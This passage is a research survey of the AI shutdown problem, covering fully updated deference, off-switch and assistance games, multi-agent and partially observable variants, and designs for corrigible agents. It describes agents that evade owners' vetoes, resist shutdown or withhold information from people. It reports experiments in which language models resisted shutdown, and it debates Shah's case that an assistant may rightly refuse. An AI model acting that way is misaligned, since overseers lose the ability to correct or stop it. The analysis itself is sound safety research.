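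Yudkowsky answered that an agent doesn't have to be certain before it stops exploring. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts without losing too much in the process. Suppose the robot is 97% sure of the bedroom, and another month of reading would settle the question. Settling it would raise the expected score from 0.97 to 1, but if a month's delay lowers the score by 0.05, the robot stops reading and starts building. That is sensible if it really has a 97% chance of being right. A misspecified robot stops reading at the same point, even though the 97% doesn't measure its chance of being right.

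Russell also argued that a small error in the prior might be harmless. Suppose the prior rules out the true utility function but includes one close enough that an AI maximising it would give people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had. People would probably still be far better off than if they had worked alone.

This is true by Russell's definition, which measures the error by what people end up with. Two utility functions can agree almost everywhere and still lead to very different results. Suppose the robot scores 999 of 1,000 designs for the study correctly but greatly overrates the other one, which has shelves across the doorway. If the robot picks the design with the highest score, it will pick that one. So a designer can't infer from 99.9% accuracy in this sense that the owner will get 99.9% of the benefit.

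Yudkowsky's own claim was much stronger. He considered an agent that learns values by any rule anybody knows how to state, and that updates until more evidence isn't worth gathering. He said its average utility function would then be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He didn't derive this in the exchange. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems give it some support, since they show that designers have to supply assumptions about people that they can't test with data. The theorems don't show that every set of assumptions a designer could write down is disastrously wrong.

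Alexander had written that having an AI learn values only moves the difficulty up a level, because someone still has to write the rules for learning them correctly. Russell compared this approach to writing an algorithm for the square root of a trillion-digit number, with a proof that it works, instead of guessing the answer. By Alexander's reasoning, he said, computer science had never made any progress. Yudkowsky agreed that looking for a correct rule is progress towards an AI that people could trust to act without supervision. But he said it isn't progress on shutdown, because if the programmers left out one line of the rule, the AI would not let them add it later.

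Alexander declined to pick a winner. He thought Russell was right unless the AI could end up with a model of human values that is wrong and can't be corrected, in which case Yudkowsky was right.

### Asking permission to keep learning

Russell also argued from the off-switch game itself. Theorem 1 holds whatever action the agent proposes, so that action could be "do nothing, keep observing". If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell saw no problem with an agent that keeps doing it. If it might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the agent should ask first, like any other agent in the game.

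In the study, the robot could announce that it wants to stay on, read the letters and then build. Suppose there is a probability $h$ that staying on would do serious damage, worth −10, and the owner can tell whether it would. Otherwise staying on is worth 0.95, and shutting down is worth 0.7 either way. If the owner decides by the robot's own payoff, they stop the robot only when it would do damage:

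$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ask}] = 0.95(1-h) + 0.7h, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{stay on without asking}] = 0.95(1-h) - 10h.$$

Asking is never worse, and it is better whenever $h$ is above zero, so the robot has no reason to evade this owner in order to learn first. This owner would also walk towards the switch only if shutting down really was better, so a robot that knew this would shut down when it saw them coming. Russell's reply succeeds to this extent.

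The answer changes if some of the owner's vetoes look like mistakes when judged by the robot's payoff. Let $m$ be the probability that the owner stops the robot when staying on would have been harmless. Each of these vetoes lowers the robot's payoff by 0.25, from 0.95 to 0.7. The robot does better by evading the owner when $0.25(1-h)m$ is more than $10.7h$.

| Probability that staying on does damage | Value of staying on without asking | Value of asking an owner who never errs | The robot evades the owner if $m$ is above |
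|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.939 | 0.950 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 0.895 | 0.949 | 22% |
| 2% | 0.731 | 0.945 | 87% |
| 3% | 0.622 | 0.943 | never |

So a slight risk of doing damage is enough to make the robot ask, as Russell said, but only if it trusts the owner's vetoes. And if the robot is sure that observing is harmless, the case Russell thought unproblematic, it will stop asking if it has even the slightest suspicion that the owner might wrongly say no.

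An owner's veto might look mistaken for either of two reasons. One owner wants a library but presses the switch because they underestimate how much the robot would learn from the letters. This owner is wrong by their own standards and will probably be happier if the robot evades them. Another owner wants the study left alone, so they reject every proposal to find out which kind of room to build. The robot scores an untouched study at 0, so it can't explain the refusals by a preference for leaving the study alone. It can suppose instead that staying on is dangerous or that the owner often makes mistakes. If it concludes that the owner makes mistakes, its estimate of $m$ rises with each refusal until it stops asking.

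A robot that was certain its owner never erred would have to attribute every refusal to danger. As long as it initially gave danger some probability, it would shut down each time, even with the wrong list of rooms. The robot's trust in the second owner's judgement protects that owner, and its uncertainty about values adds no protection. But a robot with that much trust would also obey an owner with poor judgement, such as a toddler.

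### Vendrov and Christiano on what remains of the problem

Ivan Vendrov argued in 2022 that fully updated deference is a weak objection to building AI that is uncertain about values. Most of the alignment researchers Vendrov knew thought the approach unpromising, and they cited this objection most often. In Yudkowsky's example, the true human utility function isn't one of the three candidates. Every advocate of the approach would agree that the prior has to include the true function, so Vendrov added it and asked whether any problem remained.

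The agent now resists because it believes shutdown would be bad by the true utility function. People should be glad it stays on if it is right, and if it is wrong, it has made an ordinary mistake, which more capable agents should make less often. A reader objected that what counts as a mistake depends partly on the agent's meta-utility function, which greater intelligence wouldn't correct. The objection holds for a misspecified agent, but Vendrov had set misspecification aside as a separate problem.

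Vendrov took more seriously the difficulty that developers may select AI systems for getting things done more than for having accurate beliefs, so keeping beliefs well calibrated could put a system at a disadvantage. Vendrov read *Human Compatible* as a call to improve how AI reasons about uncertainty faster than its ability to choose effective actions, and accepted that this might be too great a disadvantage in practice. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference combines two others: a wrong prior and the disadvantage of staying well calibrated.

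Vendrov mentions the Solomonoff prior, which excludes nothing because it gives some probability to every computer program, with more to shorter ones. But Vendrov says an agent might never be able to reason with it in practice. Another reader asked how such an agent would work out what its camera images imply about each candidate utility function. The agent would need a model of how values lead to behaviour, which even the broadest prior over utility functions doesn't provide. Vendrov's fix therefore meets only one of the two conditions for a well-specified agent.

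Christiano agreed with much of Vendrov's analysis but drew a less favourable conclusion. Once an agent has updated on all the evidence, uncertainty no longer makes it corrigible, so designers still need a procedure that would reach the right values given unlimited data. Many researchers think finding such a procedure is extremely hard, and they became interested in corrigibility because it might let them do without one. The argument about fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about values doesn't remove the need for this procedure.

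Christiano saw two possible reasons for optimism. The limit might be a long way off, or the other difficulties of learning values might turn out to be solvable. After a conversation with Russell, Christiano understood him to accept that the problem may be hard in the limit, but to hope that cognitive science can keep pace with AI, so that designers would always have a prior good enough for the systems of the day. Christiano found this mostly plausible for a short period, or if AI did much of the cognitive science.

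Christiano doubted, though, that uncertainty prevents the worst outcomes. People obviously don't want an AI to kill them, so if an AI killed everyone, uncertainty about their preferences would probably not be the reason. A robot that is unsure whether its owner wants a library or a bedroom still knows not to burn the house down. If it burned the house down anyway, the cause would be something other than a lack of evidence about what the owner wants.

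### An assistant that is right to refuse

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned whether people should always want an AI to let them turn it off. If a toddler in a tantrum wishes its parents dead, parents who cared only about the toddler still wouldn't kill themselves. Shah did not object to a well-specified assistant that behaves the same way, since it would have most of the other good properties of a corrigible agent.

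Shah was also not worried that such an assistant ends up optimising a fixed reward. People fear fixed rewards because they expect designers to get them wrong, but this assistant would take great care to get its reward right. Suppose it has a billion years to do something useful. A thousand years of study would take up a millionth of that time, and would be worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the remaining years. Yudkowsky's point about when exploration stops is therefore weaker when a great deal is at stake and delay loses little value, but only if the study can lead to the right answer.

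Shah didn't think anyone knew how to specify the space of rewards or the model of people correctly, and called assistance games "math poetry about what we want". Shah also thought the margin for error might be narrow, because a slightly wrong model of people could lead to slightly wrong values and then to catastrophe. But Shah wasn't sure an error in the model could easily hide the fact that people don't want to be murdered, because there is so much evidence for it.

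A commenter replied that the lack of an off switch is what makes the margin narrow. The commenter also thought a noisily rational model would fail on large questions. Someone who wants a better world could in principle write a short program that would bring it about, but they almost certainly won't write it today, and the model would treat this as evidence that they don't want a better world. Shah agreed that the lack of an off switch was bad for safety margins and suggested that a realistic agent would also learn from what people tell it.

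In the toddler comparison, the adult knows better than the child, as a well-specified robot would know better than its owner once it had learned enough. But the owner needs some way to know that their robot is well-specified. If they were 95% sure that it was, letting it overrule them would have a 95% chance of gaining them 0.25, by raising their payoff from 0.7 to 0.95. If a misspecified robot would leave them 10 worse off, the expected result is 0.95 × 0.25 − 0.05 × 10, or about −0.26, so they would be better off with a robot that always stops when told to.

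### Arguments from 2025 and 2026

Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) argues that testing and patching an AI won't reveal faults that appear only in untested conditions. In the discussion below it, Roger Dearnaley maintained that a Bayesian agent can always be corrected. However confident the evidence has made it, equally strong contrary evidence will undo that confidence. If the sun stopped rising in the east, people would soon stop believing that it always does. An agent whose hypotheses make its owner's behaviour a one-in-a-billion coincidence should suspect that it has left out a hypothesis.

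Gillen replied that this agent accepts corrections only up to a point, whereas corrigibility is supposed to last even if the designers got the goals wrong. Dearnaley thought this was impossible, because any rational agent whose mind people kept changing would eventually conclude that they were confused or lying. Dearnaley was willing to let the agent stop deferring once it could work out human values at least as well as people could by correcting it. The disagreement is again about which agent they mean.

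Dearnaley's claim about contrary evidence holds only if the agent counts a protest as contrary. The robot with the papers counted protests as support. Looking for a missing hypothesis is good advice, but Bayes' rule doesn't supply new hypotheses, so designers would have to add another procedure, which could be slow and could find the wrong answer. The robot with no concept of noise expected its owner to ask for a closed window on 10% of mornings, but the true figure was 20%. It would take about 470 mornings for the orders to become a billion times more probable under the true figure than under the robot's assumption. Even then, the robot could conclude that its owner makes twice as many mistakes as it had thought, and keep ignoring the orders.

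*The Veto Variable* argues that human override works against an agent's goal, whatever that goal is, but makes an exception for agents with well-founded uncertainty and a correct model of people. It calls this exception the strongest available reply to its own thesis and acknowledges that corrigibility research is trying to build such agents. This is close to saying that the thesis holds only for agents that are not well specified.

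On the defenders' side, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game. Each of the agent's options pairs an ordinary act with a variable that is 1 if the agent shuts down and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can block a shutdown by setting the variable to 0 or cause one by setting it to 1. When shutdown is due, some alternative must always be at least as good as blocking it, and when shutdown isn't due, some alternative must always be at least as good as causing it. The theory can then express the shutdown problem, but the agent still needs a correct model of the person.

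*The Specification Trap* raises the more basic doubt that people may have no true utility function for the prior to include. If so, no agent of this kind could be well-specified, and the reassuring half of Vendrov's argument would never apply. The size of the error would still matter, though, and a single utility function may not misrepresent a person very badly on a question like what to do with a study.

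### Whether anyone can build such an agent

A separate complaint is that nobody knows how to make a modern AI uncertain about human values. Alexander pointed out that developers train a neural network by rewarding good results, which leaves no obvious place for an instruction such as "maximise what people want, which you don't yet know". Russell replied that this applies only to systems built purely on deep learning, and that game-playing programs such as AlphaZero combine a network with conventional search. Yudkowsky conceded that such programs can pursue simple goals in artificial worlds that their programmers fully understand, but said that nobody could direct one at real objects beyond its sensors. Shah thought assistance games would suit AI based on explicit planning. In scaled-up deep learning, though, the intelligent part is a program that training finds, and many programs that behave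 the same way in training don't reason about human wishes.

Since then researchers have built several agents of this kind. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps a person build a house in a world based on Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. A standard learning algorithm failed, mostly because placing blocks tended to lose points early in training, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated prediction from action. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next moves and proposes actions, and a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero uses these predictions to decide what to do.

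When helping a simulated person build houses it had not seen before, the assistant built 27% of the structure and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that learned by imitation. It also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

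This answers the complaint for a kind of world Yudkowsky had already conceded. The goal was an exact grid of blocks, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the experiment's design made the assistant's prior nearly right. Modelling people was harder. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of people and chose one that combined planning with imitation of five people over 18 sessions. They also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and warned that this could be dangerous because it might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Theorem 1 assumes a shared payoff, which rules out that incentive.

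Language models raise a different difficulty, because nobody can list in advance everything a user might want. Ma, Qu and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (August 2025) that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern agents based on language models. Existing versions assumed that a person's preferences stay fixed and come from a known set. Someone shopping for a cake may start with "cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for twelve, and only then mention that it can't contain dairy. In the method of Ma and colleagues, a language model proposes possible goals during the conversation, compares them in pairs for fit, and drops the unlikely ones. The agent can therefore add a hypothesis that its designers never thought of, which is what Dearnaley's argument requires. But the language model has to generate that hypothesis, and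 Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method converges on the right goals.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original theory. Its assistant keeps a short, weighted list, in plain language, of what the user might mean. Before acting, it considers the answers it might get to a question, estimates how well it could act after hearing them, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting at once. On household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

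Ordinary language models didn't show this behaviour by default. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had models reason for longer, the models generally asked for fewer clarifications and apparently used the extra reasoning to improve their answers. That fits Shah's worry that training may not produce a program that reasons about what people want. In the new assistant, the uncertainty is in a procedure that the researchers wrote around the language model. The model still proposes the hypotheses, predicts the user's replies and scores the results, so an error in its picture of people would affect every step.

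The assistant also asked fewer questions when users could correct it afterwards, because it could act, see whether they objected, and try again. This is efficient for answering questions, where a wrong answer does little harm, but in the case of the papers on the study floor, the correction would come too late.

None of these experiments included an off switch that the agent could evade, so they show that people can build agents with uncertain goals but don't test whether those agents would accept shutdown. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that looks only one question or correction ahead, so it can't form a long plan to stay on and learn. They list this as a limitation and call for efficient ways to look further ahead. An agent that looked further ahead would ask better questions, but it could also work out how much it would lose by being off.

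## Private information, repeated play and the cost of asking

An agent that shares the person's payoff and starts from a correct prior can still have a reason not to defer. Theorem 1 of the off-switch game also assumes that the game lasts one round, the person never errs, asking doesn't reduce the payoff, and the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, dropped the first three assumptions one at a time. Later papers dropped the fourth and added a second agent to the game.

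### A hundred rounds instead of one

Freedman and Gleave give the agent more options. It can carry out or propose any of several actions, switch itself off, or do nothing for a round. It keeps all these options after the person has answered, so the person can order a shutdown but can't force one. The game lasts a hundred rounds unless the agent switches off earlier, and the payoffs are summed across rounds.

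Suppose the household robot can spend each evening filing its owner's papers, which is worth −1, or dusting the shelves, which is worth 1. It proposes filing on the first evening, and the owner, who never errs, tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that filing does no good. In a one-round game it would switch off, but with 99 evenings left, it does nothing that evening and proposes dusting on the next. Even if it saw only a 1% chance that the owner would welcome dusting, the proposal would have an expected value of 0.99 over the remaining evenings, compared with 0 for shutting down. If asking loses nothing, any chance above zero justifies another proposal, so the robot stays on until it has nothing left to propose.

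Unlike the robot that read letters, this one gets evidence only from its owner. It disregards the order because the owner can give only two answers, and "shut down" is the only way to reject the plan. Freedman and Gleave add a third answer, which tells the robot to drop the plan but stay on. An owner who wants the shelves dusted will now choose that answer, so an order to shut down means the robot has nothing useful to offer, and the robot has no reason to resist it.

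The repair works only if the robot trusts the owner not to mix up the two answers. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the owner would welcome dusting, and a 1% chance that an owner who would welcome it says "shut down" by mistake. After a shutdown order, the chance that dusting is welcome is still about 1%. If the annoyance of being disregarded lowers the owner's utility by 0.5, the robot obeys when 50 evenings or fewer remain and stays on when there are more, because over enough evenings even a 1% chance that dusting is welcome outweighs the annoyance.

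### Plans that are too long to judge

In the repeated game, the robot may ask for approval of a whole plan, including what it will do after each possible answer. Freedman and Gleave argue that people will judge such plans less reliably than single actions. They imagine someone who approves a good plan 90% of the time and stops it by mistake the other 10%, but they don't work out when the robot would stop listening to that person.

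Suppose the owner misjudges each step of a plan 1% of the time, and a single misjudged step makes the verdict wrong. The owner's error rate is then about 10% for a ten-step plan and 40% for a fifty-step plan. With the study's stakes, a gain of 10 or a loss of 20, the threshold from the game-theoretic reanalysis implies that a robot that is 80% confident stops waiting when the error rate passes one third, which happens at 41 steps.

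As a workaround, the owner could approve only plans in which the robot asks again before every small step. The owner can easily check that a plan has this form, and then has to judge only one step at a time. A commenter on the post doubted that small steps are safe to judge, because a person who approved the individual bits that an AI sent over the internet would have no idea what they were allowing. A co-author shared this worry and added that nothing determines how big a step should be. Making paperclips could count as one step, as part of the larger step of running a factory, or as many steps, one for each bend in a wire.

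The same commenter thought Freedman and Gleave had picked out the wrong assumption, because human error is mostly harmless if the agent is well-specified.

That answers the worry about outcomes well, but it doesn't restore deference. The robot in the study knew its owner's error rate and still acted without asking once it was confident enough. A correct model of human error means that disobedience benefits the person, but doesn't prevent it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems also imply that an agent can't learn such a model from behaviour alone. The author who replied considered a perfect model of people out of reach and preferred agents that can tolerate a wrong one, perhaps by staying unsure among several models.

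### When a question costs something

Asking before every step means that the number of questions grows with the length of the job. Each one takes up the person's attention and makes the agent wait. With an owner who never errs, a question about a plan that looks good is worth the harm that a veto would be expected to prevent:

$$\text{ask if}\quad P(U<0)\;\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0] \;>\; c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of asking. Suppose a tidying job has 1,000 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of doing damage worth 20, and each question costs the owner 0.05. A question prevents an expected loss of 0.02, so the robot doesn't ask. Over the whole job, asking every time would cost 50 and save 20.

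*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* also includes a penalty for each message, and leaving the decision to the person takes one more message than acting. With any penalty, however small, an agent that is certain of a rational person's utilities always disables the switch instead of being indifferent. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who wants to keep the switch shouldn't penalise the agent for communicating.

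The off-switch game, though, uses a single move for both acting without asking and disabling the switch. A robot that skips a question to save its owner's time gains nothing by also disabling the switch. Freedman and Gleave point out that such a robot doesn't let the person veto an action in advance but will still stop when told. They aren't sure whether to call it corrigible, and they think people may well prefer it to a robot that keeps asking whether to switch itself off.

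### Near-corrigible behaviour

Freedman and Gleave conclude from the three cases that a proof of corrigibility in an abstract game is weak evidence about a real system, because modest changes to the game can break the result. But they noticed that disobedience in their games was usually mild. The agent tended to hold back until it knew more, and seldom went ahead with the plan that had prompted the shutdown order. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, and ask whether anyone can define a looser version and put a limit on the harm it allows.

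The description fits the robot that let an evening go by, which ignored the order to shut down but believed what the order implied about filing and never filed the papers. It doesn't fit a robot that takes the order for a mistake, since that robot carries on with the plan its owner rejected. Carey's faulty robot does the same. So the mild behaviour depends on the agent accepting the person's veto as evidence, and an agent with a wrong model may not do so.

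The commenter doubted that CIRL agents are near-corrigible in general, and the author replied that the claim covered only some of the behaviour in the post. The commenter also objected that CIRL lets people correct what the agent believes about its goal, but not how it forms those beliefs. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about the meta-utility function.

In the same discussion, Gleave questioned whether strict corrigibility is attainable or even desirable. Gleave favoured an assistant that asks only when it is really unsure, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. Gleave described CIRL as aiming for the greatest benefit to the person, and corrigibility as aiming never to do the wrong thing, even when the system's model is wrong. A practical system needs some of each, and Gleave knew of no good theory for combining them.

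### An agent that knows something the person doesn't

Andrew Garber and five colleagues, including Russell, kept the single round, the rational person and the absence of a penalty for asking, and changed only who knows what. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, chance picks a state of the world $S$, and the person and the agent each observe part of it. They then play the off-switch game as before, and both receive $u_a(S)$ if the action goes ahead and $u_o(S)$ if it doesn't. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of strategies, one for each player, with the highest expected payoff.

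In the paper's main example, a person wants an agent to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The agent has code that works on only one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Person's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
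|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, a person with version 1.0 can't tell which code they are approving. Their average payoff from approving is −1, the mean of +3 and −5, so they refuse. A person with version 2.0 would get +2 on average, so they agree. The overall expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

If the agent instead runs the old-version code without asking and asks only about the new-version code, and the person answers as before, the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best the pair can achieve. The whole gain comes from the case where the person has version 1.0 and the code is harmless, because they would have refused it for fear of a crash. The agent takes the decision away from the person even though they are perfectly rational and it has exactly the same goal, because they would have had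 to decide without the agent's information.

Garber and colleagues regard waiting as a silent message. A person who knows the agent's strategy can work out that any question concerns the new-version code. In this example, the person doesn't need that inference, because the same answers are best either way.

Theorem 1 of the off-switch game avoids this problem because its agent knows nothing useful that the person doesn't. More generally, if the agent's observation adds nothing to the person's ($O^{A} \perp S \mid O^{H}$), there is a best pair of strategies in which the agent always waits, even if the person doesn't know everything. If the person's observation adds nothing to the agent's, there is a best pair in which the agent never waits.

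### When better information makes deference rarer

Between these extremes, one might expect an agent to defer more as the person learns more. Better information for either side never lowers the payoff of the best pair of strategies, but it can make the agent wait less often. Garber and colleagues show this with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

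| Person's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version, they refuse on 1.0 and 1.1 and agree on 2.0. The agent does best to ask every time, for an expected payoff of 1. If the person can see the whole number, they also agree on 1.1, which is right for code B but wrong for code A, and they can't tell which code the agent has. The agent now does best to run code A without asking and to ask only about code B. Every run then goes ahead except the crash worth −5, and the expected payoff is 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the agent still asked every time.

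Giving the agent less information can also make it ask less often. In another example, an agent offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. This always helps a novice. For an expert it is worth −4 if there are few bugs, −1 if there are some and +2 if there are many. An agent that can distinguish all three cases acts alone only when there are many bugs. One that can't tell "some" from "many" acts alone in both cases, because fixing the bugs still helps the expert on average, and asks only when there are few.

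Both results hold even if the person draws no conclusion from the agent's asking. Giving such a person more information can also lower the payoff. In one example, the payoff is 1/2 when the person sees only part of their situation and 1/3 when they see all of it, so the agent would have a reason to keep them less informed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proved that the best assistant must sometimes interfere with what a person observes, even when the person plays perfectly.

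### Letting the two communicate

The agent with the file-deletion code could tell the person which version the code is for. The person would then approve it exactly when it works, and the payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. In general, if the agent has enough different messages to report everything it observes, there is a best pair of strategies in which it always defers. If the person can report everything they observe, there is a best pair in which the agent never defers, because it can make the decision itself.

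According to Proposition 5.8, a limited set of messages can make matters worse. The table below simplifies the example behind this result. The agent sees which of three plans is available, the person sees which of four situations they are in, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| Person's situation | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| Second | −10 | +5 | −1 |
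| Third | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| Fourth | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without messages, the agent does best to ask every time. The person agrees only in the fourth situation, and the payoff is 30/12. If the agent has two words, "red" and "blue", it says "red" for plan 1 and "blue" for plan 2, so the person can also safely agree to plan 1 in the first situation and to plan 2 in the second. If it also said "red" for plan 3, "red" would be less informative and the payoff would be 39/12. It gets 39.5/12 by carrying out plan 3 without asking. An agent with two words therefore stops asking about a third of its plans, but it would ask about all of them again if it had a third word. (The table uses 1.5 where Garber and colleagues print a value equivalent to 1, because their value makes the two strategies tie.) Garber and colleagues can make deference as rare as they like by making plan 3 more common.

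By Proposition 5.9, taking away some of the person's messages can also make the agent ask less often. In the example, when the person can send one yes-or-no signal beforehand, the agent asks 40% of the time, acts alone 20% of the time and switches itself off the other 40%. Without the signal, it asks 20% of the time, switches itself off 80% of the time and never acts alone. Fewer questions therefore don't always mean that an agent is avoiding shutdown. Here, removing the signal makes the agent more cautious and lowers the payoff from 1.3 to 1.

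These examples prove that the effects are possible, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they would arise in practice. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes a design that would defer in this game regardless.

### Two agents and one switch

An agent that would defer if it were alone may not defer when another agent is present. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies agents that simultaneously choose whether to act, wait or switch themselves off. A noisily rational person then chooses among the options the agents have left open. Everyone receives the same payoff, but the agents may have different beliefs about it.

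They start by simplifying the condition for a single agent whose belief is a bell curve. It waits exactly when

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The robot in the study, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12, therefore waits if its owner's noise $\beta$ is at most 18.

In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 on average and the other's to lose 0.48. The standard deviations and $\beta$ are all 1, so the limit is 0.5, and either agent would wait if the other were off. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the firm earns 40% of what the first would have earned alone plus 60% of what the second would have. Each cell gives agent 1's expected payoff, then agent 2's.

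| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Both agents prefer the bottom right cell to the top left. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by launching, and agent 2 then does better by launching too. An agent that waits gives the manager the chance to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. The only stable outcome is that both launch without asking the manager.

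With these numbers, both agents are close to the limit, and agent 1 gains only 0.02 from its first step away from waiting. Agrawal and colleagues say that similar failures appear with many other ways of combining payoffs. They prove that if the payoffs simply add up, any number of agents are corrigible as a group exactly when each is corrigible alone. A small departure from simple addition is enough to break this. Suppose both agents expect each campaign to earn 0.4, and running both brings an extra 0.15. An agent that expects the other to launch now values its own campaign at 0.55, which is above the limit, so it launches too. These two agents agree about everything, so the failure doesn't require disagreement.

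### When the person is better off without a question

In these games, whether an agent defers does not determine whether the person benefits. The robot that skips a costly question does what a well-informed assistant should do, and so does the one that suggests dusting after its owner has rejected filing. The advertising agents do harm, because the firm would expect to earn more if both waited, whichever of them is right about the campaigns.

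The agent that runs old-version code without asking also helps the person, even if it sometimes mistakes new-version code for old. A person with version 2.0 would have approved the code anyway, so the mistake matters only on version 1.0, where running the code brings 3 if the agent is right and −5 if it is wrong. Refusing brings 0, so the person gains as long as the agent is wrong less than 37.5% of the time. If the agent can tell the person what it knows, though, there is no reason to leave them out, because they do even better by deciding with that information.

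Garber and colleagues add that a payoff function may leave out part of what a person cares about. For example, someone might mind an agent running code on their computer without permission. In the file-deletion game, acting at once gains an average of 1.5 each time. If the intrusion matters more than that to the person, the agent should ask first, but it won't unless its designers included the intrusion in the payoff.

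Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because the right response to a shutdown request may depend on them. The definition also allows an agent to encourage such a request if its own actions would lead to catastrophe. Designers could then let an agent dust without asking and still require it to stop whenever serious damage is possible. But if the agent decides which circumstances it is in, it relies on the same model of the world and of people that guides its other decisions. Carey's faulty robot, which was certain that clearing the study could only do good, would conclude that its circumstances didn't require it to stop.

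## Shutdown that does not depend on the agent's estimate of value

The objectors concluded that an agent should remain willing to shut down even if the rest of the system has errors. In the off-switch game, the robot stops only because it takes its owner's order as evidence about value, so misinterpreting that evidence can keep it running.

### Carey's three requirements

Carey proposed a small module that watches for shutdown commands, with code simple enough for people to verify rigorously. The agent around the module has to meet three requirements:

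1. The module can override the agent's actions.
2. The agent has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The agent has some small incentive to keep the module.

These should hold even if the reward function, the prior or the agent's list of possible actions is badly wrong.

An agent that is ordered to stop can still decide whether to obey, so the first requirement calls for an override, which stops the agent whatever it has decided. The second requirement is meant to rule out routes like the garden door, which let Carey's faulty robot avoid its override.

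*ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing how AI agents respond to shutdown requests, leaves the choice with the agent. The test inserts a shutdown request into the recorded conversation from a task. The agent can stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or ask a controller to check the operator's digital signature. Confirming the signature verifies the order but doesn't stop the agent, which still has to decide how to respond.

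When the agent can choose whether to comply, the wording of the order can matter. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time to finish some maths problems. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% or less in two of them but only to 72% in the third, Grok 4. In a follow-up by other researchers, telling three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. An override would have worked with any wording. Thorstad takes the experimental results as weak evidence about catastrophic cases, since continuing did no harm in the experiment.

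Carey's third requirement raises the question of how large the incentive must be. In the last of Carey's games, the robot went through the garden for a gain of 0.01. A reward of 0.05 for staying within reach of the module would have prevented that detour, but not one worth 0.1. A faulty reward function can make the gain from a detour look very large, so designers can't choose a safe incentive without some limit on what the agent thinks it can gain.

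### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi sets such a limit. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five separate scores, listed here from the highest weight to the lowest:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for the person's decision, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing whether the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
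4. Caution: a penalty for actions that change what it will be possible to achieve afterwards.
5. The task: the ordinary payoff, which must stay between $-B$ and $B$.

If $\alpha_i$ is the weight on score $i$, deference comes first when

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

Similar conditions give truthfulness and caution priority over the task. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an agent with these weights always waits when it can, leaves the switch working and tells the truth.

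Suppose Carey's faulty robot, which values clearing the study at up to 54, has weights of 240, 200, 120, 110 and 1. Acting instead of waiting lowers its deference score by 2, which reduces its weighted total by 480. The most it could gain on the task is 108, the distance from −54 to 54. Even if lying and doing something irreversible improved its other scores as much as possible, the total gain would be 458. Because this is less than 480, the robot waits and its owner can stop it, even though the sign error is still there.

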